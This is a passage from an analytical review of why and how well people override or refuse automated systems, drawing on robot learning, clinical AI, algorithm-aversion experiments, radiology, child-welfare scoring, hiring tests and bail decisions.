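Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a more general test and tried it with people. Their robot has a list of features that a person might care about, such as how close a cup stays to the table. A possible goal is a set of weights on those features, which gives every motion a cost. The robot assumes that the probability of a person choosing a particular motion is proportional to

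e^(−β × cost)

In this formula, β works the opposite way from the β in the off-switch game. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at a high β she nearly always chooses the motion that scores best in the formula. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β together with the weights, and they call this estimate situational confidence.

Suppose a person can choose among ten motions, and the one she chooses scores 3 units worse than the best one under every goal in the robot's model. At β = 1, the best motion is about 20 times as probable as hers, so hers has a probability below 5%. At β = 0, all ten motions are equally probable, so hers has a probability of 10%. Her choice is therefore evidence for β = 0 over β = 1. The estimate of β falls for every goal when none of them explains what people do, but if one goal fits well, that goal gains probability and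 its β is high.

In the first experiments, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right goal. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a distance the model did not include, confidence was low for every goal.

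From a different starting position, some of the motions that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently but wrongly inferred that the laptop was what mattered. A missing goal can therefore go unnoticed if a known one explains the same behaviour.

Corrections need a quicker method, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push, u, with the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

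estimated β = k ÷ [2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight given to effort. If someone pushes the arm straight down, the push moves the cup efficiently toward the table, so β is high. If she mostly twists the arm to keep the cup upright, and the robot's model includes only distance to the table, much of her effort looks wasted and β is low. The robot then changes its goal in proportion to the probability that a feature in its model explains the push. Twelve more people each gave single corrections, and the estimated β was significantly higher when the model included the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

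In the final study, another 12 people corrected the arm during four tasks. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the relevant feature was missing from the robot's list. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with one that kept β fixed. Their method left the robot's motion significantly closer to the one people had been told to teach when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two methods did about equally well when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, including fewer wrong changes that they had to undo.

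The benefit came from learning less from corrections that the robot could not explain, but the robot did not discover that the cup should stay upright. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when confidence is low, the robot could stop and ask for clarification or, in some settings, ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it would be risky in a workplace. If an operator overrides a schedule because she heard a bearing grinding, and the system has no feature for that sound, her override would look like random error.

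A low β can also mean that the person is erratic or that the robot's model of how people choose is wrong, and the method can't distinguish these from a missing goal. A robot with a very long list of features may also find a goal to fit almost any single correction. Bobu and colleagues expect that only many varied corrections would then reveal the missing goal.

The natural next step is to ask people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own β. A feature that people attend to varies little between demonstrations, so wide variation suggests that they did not care about it or failed to show that they did. The robot tells them which feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, this recovered people's goals better than asking at random. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same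 kind of detection to direct people's attention when the robot asks which behaviour they prefer. Merker and colleagues assume that the feature is already on a list of candidates, so their method finds goals that people taught badly but would miss a goal that nobody had listed.

### Clinicians' overrides as preference data

Singh and colleagues propose training medical AI on clinicians' overrides. They model this on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers is better. An override is a similar comparison, since the clinician has in effect said that another treatment is better for this patient. It can be more informative, because the alternative comes from an expert and the patient's later health may show whether the clinician was right. A small change of dose also shows that the recommendation was nearly right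 and whether it was too high or too low.

Not every override expresses a preference about treatment, so the framework sorts them into five types and assigns each a different use.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the developers should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that the system does not | The patient information the system uses |
| Judgement | Has the same information and disagrees | The system's ranking of treatments |
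| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing; leave the override out of training |
| Protocol | Has to follow a local rule | The system's record of local rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and the support offered |

Clinicians do not label their overrides this way. The system would have to infer the type from the alternative they chose, their past overrides, what their colleagues did and any reason they gave.

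To allow for skill, Singh and colleagues give each clinician a score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The score can change over time. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative to the recommendation rises with

β(κ) × (value of the alternative − value of the recommendation), where β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

through the same S-shaped curve as in the off-switch game. The values also depend on how the organisation earns its money, because a clinic paid per visit may gain from a referral that does the patient no good.

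This β determines the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Suppose β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 2.5, and the two treatments differ in value by one unit, but nobody knows which is better. An override by a clinician with κ = 0.2 multiplies the odds that the alternative is better by 2.7, while an override by a clinician with κ = 1 multiplies them by 20.

Singh and colleagues intend these weights to prevent what they call suppression bias, in which a system stops recommending a treatment because too few clinicians know how to give it. For the heart drug that their nurse practitioner had never started, they imagine override rates of 15% among experienced doctors, 55% among mid-career nurse practitioners and 80% among those early in their careers. Such rates would suggest that the recommendation is usually right and that the less experienced staff need help with it, but a system that pooled the overrides might rate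 the drug a doubtful choice.

However, the formula does not fully fit this example. It assumes that less skilled clinicians choose more randomly, so even the least skilled should reject the better treatment less than half the time. An 80% override rate is a consistent habit of avoiding the drug. Lower weights would reduce the effect of that habit, but the framework also has to attribute these overrides to capability, and it can only do so by inference.

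The method is also circular, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The system estimates a clinician's skill from how well its current ranking of treatments predicts the clinician's choices, then updates the ranking mainly from the clinicians it rates as skilled. If those clinicians share a mistaken habit, the weighting amplifies it. Singh and colleagues propose to check the finished ranking against patients' outcomes and start again if the preferred treatments are associated with worse outcomes. That check needs careful causal analysis, because a patient who went to hospital after an override might have gone there anyway.

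An error can also remove the evidence that would correct it. If the system wrongly stops recommending a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept or override that recommendation, and the override rate may look excellent despite the error. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the system now ranks low and tracking those it has stopped making.

No published study has yet tested any of this. Singh and colleagues, who work at Altitude, developed the framework from experience with a single live deployment, and they say that validation of its predictions is under way. Their override rates for the heart drug are illustrations. They don't report a comparison between a system trained with skill weights and one trained without them. A hospital would need that result before letting overrides change what the system recommends.

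## Causes of refusal that lie with the worker or the employer

Workers sometimes refuse a system that suits the work well. They may distrust machines, overrate their own skill, or lose money by using the system. An investigator has to rule out these explanations before blaming the system. The record of refusals can help, because a fault usually leads different workers to refuse the same kind of output. If drivers of all ages and on every type of contract reject routes over one particular bridge, the routing software probably handles that bridge incorrectly. If refusals depend mainly on who the worker is, how the employer pays, or what went wrong last week, the cause may lie outside the system.

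### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known evidence of a bias against machines comes from the five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which involved 2,367 people. Participants bet on forecasts by either a person or a statistical model. In three experiments, the task was to predict how MBA students had ranked among their classmates, using real data such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, it was to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model used the same kinds of information that participants saw.

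The first experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see how 15 practice forecasts by the model, by themselves or by both had turned out, or to skip the practice.
2. Participants chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.
3. They earned $1 for each of those forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth.

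The second experiment showed all participants both sets of results and varied the pay rule. The airline experiments had ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast, which earned $1 if exact and 15 cents less for each rank of error. In the last experiment, participants bet on either the model or a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment.

The model was always the better bet. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's when they were about students and 90–97% more when they were about airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model and a person perform, 83% saw the model do better. Yet these participants were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. Judging from the test statistics, the gap was roughly 40 percentage points in the first experiment, about 23 points when the alternative was betting on a stranger, and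 13 to 15 points in the airline experiments. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, but seeing a person perform lowered confidence in that person in only one.

Seeing an algorithm err makes people less likely to choose it, but a majority may still do so. In the larger airline experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen it err bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

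In a workplace, this kind of aversion should appear as a jump in refusals after a visible error, including refusals of sound outputs that have little in common with the failed one. A worker who has found a real fault would probably refuse outputs more selectively.

### Preferring the algorithm

People who have not seen an algorithm err often prefer its advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants identical advice and varied only whether they described it as coming from an algorithm or from other people. Participants made an estimate, saw the advice and could then revise. The researchers measured how far they moved:

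weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, sees advice that he weighs 163 and changes the guess to 151, they have given the advice a weight of 40%.

| Task | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "people" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
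| Predicting whether someone would like a date | 38% | 26% |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, the researchers on average expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task, without showing anyone how the model had performed. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. So some apparent dislike of algorithms may be attachment to one's own judgement.

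The two sets of experiments are compatible. Participants in both were generally willing to use an algorithm at first, and Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people become less willing after seeing it make mistakes. An investigator therefore has reason to check when workers began refusing a system. If they refused it from the start, before seeing it make any mistakes, their refusal can't be a reaction to seeing it err, although they may have heard about its errors from someone else.

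Later research makes a general dislike of algorithms look even less plausible. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) summarises findings that people's responses depend on whether the task is objective or a matter of taste, and on whether the algorithm's decision is in their favour. Some patients resist medical AI because they expect it to neglect what is unique about them. The paper also notes that researchers have paid less attention to differences between individuals. This gap makes it harder for a manager to understand why two people on the same shift treat a system differently.

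### Why losing confidence can be reasonable

An observed error is evidence about future errors, so a worker who trusts a system less after seeing it fail may simply be learning. The same mistake can also justify losing more confidence in a new machine than in a familiar colleague.

Suppose a worker knows from long experience that a colleague errs on 20% of cases, and thinks a new system is equally likely to have an error rate of 5% or 30%. The system's expected error rate is 17.5%, so the worker prefers it. If its first output is wrong, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher rate to 86% and the expected error rate to about 26%. The worker should now prefer the colleague, even if the colleague also made a mistake that morning, because one more error hardly changes an estimate based on years of work.

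If the system then gets five cases in a row right, its expected error rate falls to about 19%, and the worker should go back to using it. But a worker who has switched the system off never sees those five cases, so a reasonable refusal can last longer than the reason for it. Such a refusal should fade if someone shows the worker the system's later record, whereas one based on prejudice might not.

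This argument explains part of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. They had described the model as sophisticated, and participants in the larger airline experiment who saw no practice forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Participants who had seen the model perform expected about 15, so their loss of confidence made their expectations more accurate, though still too high. However, they expected to get only about 9 exactly right themselves. On average, they still expected the model to do better than they would, which makes the decision to bet against it harder to defend.

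Participants may also have been right that the model would not improve. They thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. A fixed formula repeats an error whenever it receives the same inputs, so a worker who has seen it fail on a certain kind of case has good reason to refuse it on the next such case.

How much a worker should trust a system can also be unclear, because it depends on what the worker knows about the system's errors. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people judge from photographs whether strangers were over 21, then gave them an AI recommendation and let them revise. On average, participants moved their stated probability seven percentage points towards the recommendation, and they moved furthest when it contradicted a firm belief. Kovach and colleagues point out that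 when people don't know how a recommendation is produced, there is no single correct revision unless further assumptions are made about their beliefs. An investigator should therefore find out what workers have heard about a system's accuracy before calling their caution irrational.

### Trust and self-confidence

Most of these participants were doing an unfamiliar task and had no information that the model lacked. Skilled workers often have practice and extra information, which could justify their refusals. They also have more reason to be confident, whether or not the confidence is deserved.

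John Lee and Neville Moray studied the balance between trust and self-confidence in the early 1990s, using a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. As Dzindolet and colleagues describe the experiments, participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of its three subsystems between manual and automatic control whenever they liked. One subsystem failed occasionally. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

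Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) note in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* that people often forgo automation when their confidence in doing a task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation. So two workers who trust a controller equally may use it differently because one is more confident. Training that improves manual skill could even increase refusals without any change in the controller.

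Some of Lee and Moray's participants tended towards manual control and others towards automation, and they rarely changed a setting during a session, even after a failure. If this happens in real plants, an operator's refusal may reflect a choice made long ago, possibly in response to a fault that engineers have since repaired.

Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar role for self-confidence when they made the bonus easier to earn for some participants, who had to come within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of five. These participants were more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, although they were about as confident in the model as other participants. This kind of refusal should be most common on tasks that feel easy and among workers who rate their own skill highly. If those workers also get worse results when they refuse, overconfidence is a likely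 cause.

### How experts treat advice

Experts may be reluctant to take advice from people or algorithms. Logg and colleagues asked 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, to estimate a weight and make forecasts about Tesla's sales, sanctions after a cyberattack, and Brexit. The public relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals relied little on either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

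The accuracy result is weak evidence against the professionals because it rests on three forecasts, and one piece of advice gave only a 12% chance of sanctions that then happened. The professionals also differed from the public in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites this research for the claim that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts. But the professionals discounted human advice as well, so the result is better evidence that experts are reluctant to take advice than that they dislike machines in particular. An investigator can use the experiment's method to distinguish the two by showing workers the same recommendations and telling some that they came from a colleague and others that they came from the machine. If workers accept the recommendations attributed to the colleague but refuse those attributed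 to the machine, the label is affecting their decisions. If they refuse both equally, either they dislike taking advice or the advice is bad, and someone has to check the advice.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, studied strategic conformance, their term for how closely a machine's way of solving problems matches its user's. Their experiment with air traffic controllers removed almost all difference between the machine's solution and the controller's. Westin (2017) gives a full account in *Strategic Conformance*.

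Sixteen air traffic controllers in Ireland worked through short simulated scenarios in which two aircraft were on course to come too close, and researchers recorded how each controller separated them. About two weeks later, the controllers faced the same scenarios, rotated and with the aircraft's entry and exit points renamed, this time with what they believed was an automated adviser. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. Half of the suggestions were replays of the controller's own earlier solution, and half were a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers reported that they had not recognised their own solutions.

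Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (25%) and about 43% of their colleagues' solutions. They took an average of 4.9 seconds to respond to their own solutions and 5.9 seconds to respond to their colleagues'.

The experiment can't show that the 25% measures prejudice against machines, because nobody offered the controllers the same solutions with a human label. The instructions may also have led to more rejections. Controllers were told that each suggestion would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and were encouraged to find solutions they preferred.

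Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, followed this up with Swedish controllers. They told five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from automation and others from another controller. The group accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so there were too few rejections to compare the two sources. In a questionnaire, the controllers slightly favoured the human source, but some said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. Nine trainees rejected 22% of suggestions based on their own solutions and 33% of those based on a colleague's, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

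Controllers' own inconsistency is another possible explanation for the rejections. Fourteen controllers in the follow-up solved the same conflict four times by hand. Seven always steered the aircraft they moved first behind the other one, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller who steers behind on one day and in front on another might well reject a replay of their own solution without being biased against automation. Westin and colleagues conclude that this variation could account for the rejections, but did not establish that it did.

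The 25% rate is a useful baseline. If experienced people reject a quarter of their own solutions, a 30% rejection rate for a machine's suggestions is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the machine. In this experiment, people rejected a colleague's solutions only about 18 percentage points more often than their own. An employer could measure the baseline for its own staff by mixing their past decisions into the system's recommendations, although it would have to tell them afterwards and might lose some of their trust.

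Refusal rates can vary with workload. Controllers accepted 75% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic, and Westin suspects that they did not fully evaluate suggestions when pressed for time. A low refusal rate on a busy shift may therefore mean that workers are checking suggestions less carefully.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

A worker can also underuse a system by moving towards its answer, but not far enough. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023) with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five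 experienced specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, also improved their accuracy. A radiologist who overrode the AI because of a blood test could therefore have been right, even though the AI was usually better at reading the image.

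Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes by radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before an X-ray, and a faint shadow on the image raises the odds to 3 to 1 in favour. An AI using only the same shadow also puts the odds at 3 to 1. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent evidence multiplies them to get 9 to 1, or 90%, but the correct odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%.

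Agarwal and colleagues show that if radiologists only underweighted the AI, its predictions would still improve their accuracy. The harm comes from the second mistake, failing to allow for the overlap. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some diagnoses worse, because they would count the same shadow even more heavily.

The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. A hospital could test this by showing radiologists the AI's accuracy on cases like theirs and seeing whether they change how much weight they give it.

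### Pay, blame, status and fear of losing the job

None of these experiments put anyone's job at risk, and most rewarded accuracy. At work, a person may know that an output is right and still have a reason to refuse it.

Pay is the simplest case. A repair technician paid a fixed fee per visit earns less per hour if diagnostic software adds ten minutes to each visit, even if the software finds the right fault. The technician's refusals would be weak evidence of bad diagnoses. If pay is the main reason, refusals should fall when the employer pays for the extra time, and salaried technicians should refuse the same software less often.

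The way managers assign blame can make workers more or less likely to refuse a system's output. Suppose a system errs on 4 cases in 100 and a worker on 6. If managers blame the worker twice as much for passing on the system's mistakes as for making her own, following the system brings 8 units of blame and ignoring it brings 6, so she has a reason to refuse the more accurate system. If they instead double the blame for mistakes made when overriding, ignoring the system brings 12 units and following it brings 4, so she may accept outputs she believes are wrong. A low refusal rate can therefore reflect the employer's rules as much as the system's quality. Pressure to appear to use AI can also lower the rate.

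A professional may also lose standing by using an aid. Westin and colleagues cite research by Arkes and others in which patients gave lower ratings to physicians who seemed to use automated decision support. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a later study in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. A doctor who knows this might ignore a sound recommendation while a patient is watching. Comparing refusals in front of patients with those in a back office would help test this, if the cases are similar.

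Threatened status is harder to separate from ordinary overconfidence as a cause of refusal. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, and suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm would replace. Logg and colleagues found the same gap when they randomly assigned each person to one of the two choices. But losing a one-dollar bet to a model is much less threatening than losing professional standing, so these results are only weak evidence of what would happen at work.

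Workers who fear losing their jobs could have a reason to make a good system look bad. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said, "We should stop training radiologists now," a remark that Agarwal and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. A radiologist who believed this would have had little reason to help a hospital show that its AI worked. If such fears are driving refusals, refusals should rise when managers announce job cuts or start a trial that will decide staffing, and fall when managers credibly guarantee jobs, even if the system stays the same.

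When workers start refusing to use a system just after staff cuts, the cause may still be a fault in the system. Managers often cut staff and extend a system to new tasks in the same month, and the system may be bad at the new tasks. Workers who fear for their jobs can also be right about a fault, and they may have looked harder for it than anyone else.

### Observations that separate these causes from a fault

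Refusal may have more than one cause, so evidence of a bias or a bad incentive does not rule out a fault in the system. Each observation in the table counts against a fault only if the system and the mix of cases stayed the same.

| Explanation | Observation that would point to it instead of a fault |
|---|---|
| Aversion after an error | Workers refuse unrelated sound outputs after a visible error, and continue after seeing the system's better record |
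| Reasonable caution | Refusals fall once workers see the system's later record |
| Overconfidence | Refusals track workers' confidence in themselves, and refusing gives worse results |
| Reluctance to take advice | Workers refuse equally good advice from a colleague as often |
| Inconsistent judgement | Workers reject their own past decisions about as often |
| Too little weight on AI | Workers move towards correct outputs but stop short, and move further after learning how accurate the system is |
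| Pay or blame | Refusals change when the employer changes who gains or who takes the blame |
| Loss of standing | Workers refuse when others are watching and accept similar outputs in private |
| Fear of job loss | Refusals rise with the threat of cuts and fall after a credible guarantee |

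## Checking whether the overrides were right

Workers with no bias against a system, and nothing to gain by rejecting its outputs, can still misjudge which ones to override. To check whether they did, an investigator has to compare their decisions with the correct answers. Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and workers override 60 of the wrong ones and 50 of the correct ones.

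| | Wrong outputs | Sound outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Accepted | 40 | 850 | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Without overrides there would be 100 errors. If every override reverses the output, the workers correct 60 errors and introduce 50, which leaves 90. Only 55% of their overrides are right, but with yes-or-no outputs any rate above 50% reduces errors.

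When there are more than two possible answers, more than half of the overrides have to be right, because a worker can reject a wrong dose and then choose another wrong dose. If that happened in 15 of the 60 cases, there would be 105 errors, and the workers would have done better to accept everything.

### Unequal costs

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If they are not, overrides pay for themselves when the share that are right exceeds

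cost of overriding a sound output ÷ (cost of overriding a sound output + cost of accepting a wrong one)

Suppose the system clears aircraft parts for use, and an override means scrapping the part. If accepting a bad part costs 10 units and scrapping a good one costs 1, the break-even share is 1/11, or 9%, and the overrides in the table would cut the total cost from 1,000 to 450. If instead the parts are cheap, and accepting a bad one costs 1 unit while scrapping a good one costs 3, the break-even share is 75%, and the same overrides would raise the total cost from 100 to 190.

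The formula also applies to the kidney alerts described earlier, where reviewers judged only 12% of the overrides appropriate. Those overrides would be worthwhile overall only if obeying a bad alert did more than seven times as much harm as ignoring a good one, which seems unlikely. An investigator should decide how to weigh the two harms before seeing the results, since someone who chooses the weights afterwards can make almost any set of overrides look sensible.

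### The outcome of the path not taken

Filling in the table requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and an override often prevents anyone from finding out. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. The investigator can check only the opposite kind of override, where the algorithm recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, because then there is a record of whether he came back.

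Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans, school admissions and health care as examples.

Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded data can make a good judge look bad. The more she knows beyond that data, the more needless her detentions appear. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score and 20 of them would commit misconduct if released. A judge who knows more than the score detains 25 people, including 15 of those 20. Of the 75 she releases, 5 commit misconduct, or 6.7%. Applying that rate to the 25 detainees suggests that only about 2 of them would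 have committed misconduct, when 15 would have.

Even when the outcome of an override is visible, it is weak evidence of whether that override was right. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the result of a decision usually depends partly on events outside the decision-maker's control. For example, a judge may be right to release someone with a 5% risk of misconduct, even if that person then commits a crime. An investigator therefore has to judge overrides in groups.

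### Ways to estimate the missing outcomes

An investigator can ask experts to judge the cases without telling them what the worker decided or how the case turned out. Experts who know the outcome may see it as more predictable than it was. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, lists experiments that found this hindsight bias in jurors and professional judges. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgement for patients after cardiac arrest, because treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It applies ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and relies on experts' guesses where it is not.

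Expert review assumes reviewers can recognise the right answer from the file. Experts may disagree, and *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* describes a set of insurance claims for which the researchers could not produce a credible answer key. The file may also omit what the worker noticed. A reviewer reading a maintenance log cannot hear the noisy bearing that made the operator override the schedule, and may mark a well-informed override as a mistake.

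Random assignment can test overrides without relying on anyone's opinion. An employer can pick some overridden outputs at random, carry them out anyway and compare the results with those of the overrides it let stand. This assumes that workers keep overriding as usual even though they know some of their decisions won't count. It is also acceptable only where mistakes do little harm, so it might suit decisions about the order in which a warehouse packs its boxes, but not decisions about whether to detain defendants.

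A safer experiment randomises whether people see the system's output at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the first field trial of this kind with judges, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the algorithm's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them. This is good evidence about how judges perform overall when they have the algorithm, but good and bad overrides could have cancelled out to leave an average effect near zero.

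Researchers can also compare strict decision-makers with lenient ones. If cases are assigned to judges at random, all judges receive similar defendants. Lenient judges release many people like those whom strict judges detain, and researchers can observe how those people behave. The comparison requires that assignment is random and that all the judges have the same aim. A judge who detains people as punishment may seem bad at assessing risk when she is pursuing another aim.

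Even the most lenient judge detains some defendants, so researchers have to make a further assumption about how those defendants would have behaved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how much the data can establish when a decision-maker knows more than the records contain. For some measures of error, it derives only a range of possible values. To get an exact value, it assumes that among cases with the same recorded data, whether anyone sees the outcome is unrelated to what the outcome would be. An informed override violates that assumption, because the worker refuses the cases she has reason to think will turn out differently.

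### Child-welfare workers who saw miscalculated scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers compare the risk scores that child-welfare workers saw with the scores they should have seen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's hotline, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a program had given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. For each child, it predicted the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home and the chance of another call to the hotline, and it displayed the highest score in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the program marked the investigation as "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

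The fault made some live database queries wrongly return zero. The researchers recalculated the scores and found that most of the displayed ones were right or close, though some were far off. They left out calls that the law requires the county to investigate and others where the worker had no decision to make, which left 11,802 cases.

Workers did pay attention to the program. After its introduction, they chose different calls to investigate, and the share they selected among cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. The share of all calls they selected stayed at about 45%, probably because the county had no capacity for more.

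They also overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. They overrode 34% of all the program's "mandatory" labels and 43% of those it had assigned by mistake, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

The difference was larger where the program had underestimated the risk. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, workers selected almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They selected cases that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores.

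The investigations mostly supported these choices. Social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores between 11 and 15, but in only 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. Nobody investigated the calls that workers rejected, so we can't tell whether those rejections were right. The correct score is also only a prediction, so a worker who agreed with it could still be wrong about a particular child.

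The workers could correct for the fault without noticing it. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records, which still held the right values. They had also learned the job before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this helped, and they question whether workers hired later would do as well. They could not test these explanations because they were studying an accident after it had happened. A deliberate trial with false scores would have been unethical.

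### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Recruiters did much worse when they overrode a job test. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire rated applicants green, yellow or red, but recruiters could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms, with the median worker staying only 99 days, so the researchers used length of stay as their main measure of a good hire. Introducing the test increased length of stay by about 25%.

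They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. If a manager with one vacancy hires the only yellow applicant and passes over four green ones, that is four exceptions out of a possible four, a rate of 100%. The average rate was 22%.

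Nobody could see how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired workers who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired workers who stayed longer.

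Some applicants a manager passed over were hired by the same firm later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is imprecise.

The managers might have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. The researchers had hourly output for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign of this. The researchers could not see job offers, which is a more serious weakness. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely but still possible.

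These are averages, so some of the exceptions may have been good ones. The managers usually did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Bail judges, most of whom did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates judges who overrode an algorithm well from those who did so badly. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

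A judge may override the algorithm only because she wants to detain more people than its designers did. To control for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Because the release rates are equal, any difference in misconduct reflects which defendants the judge released.

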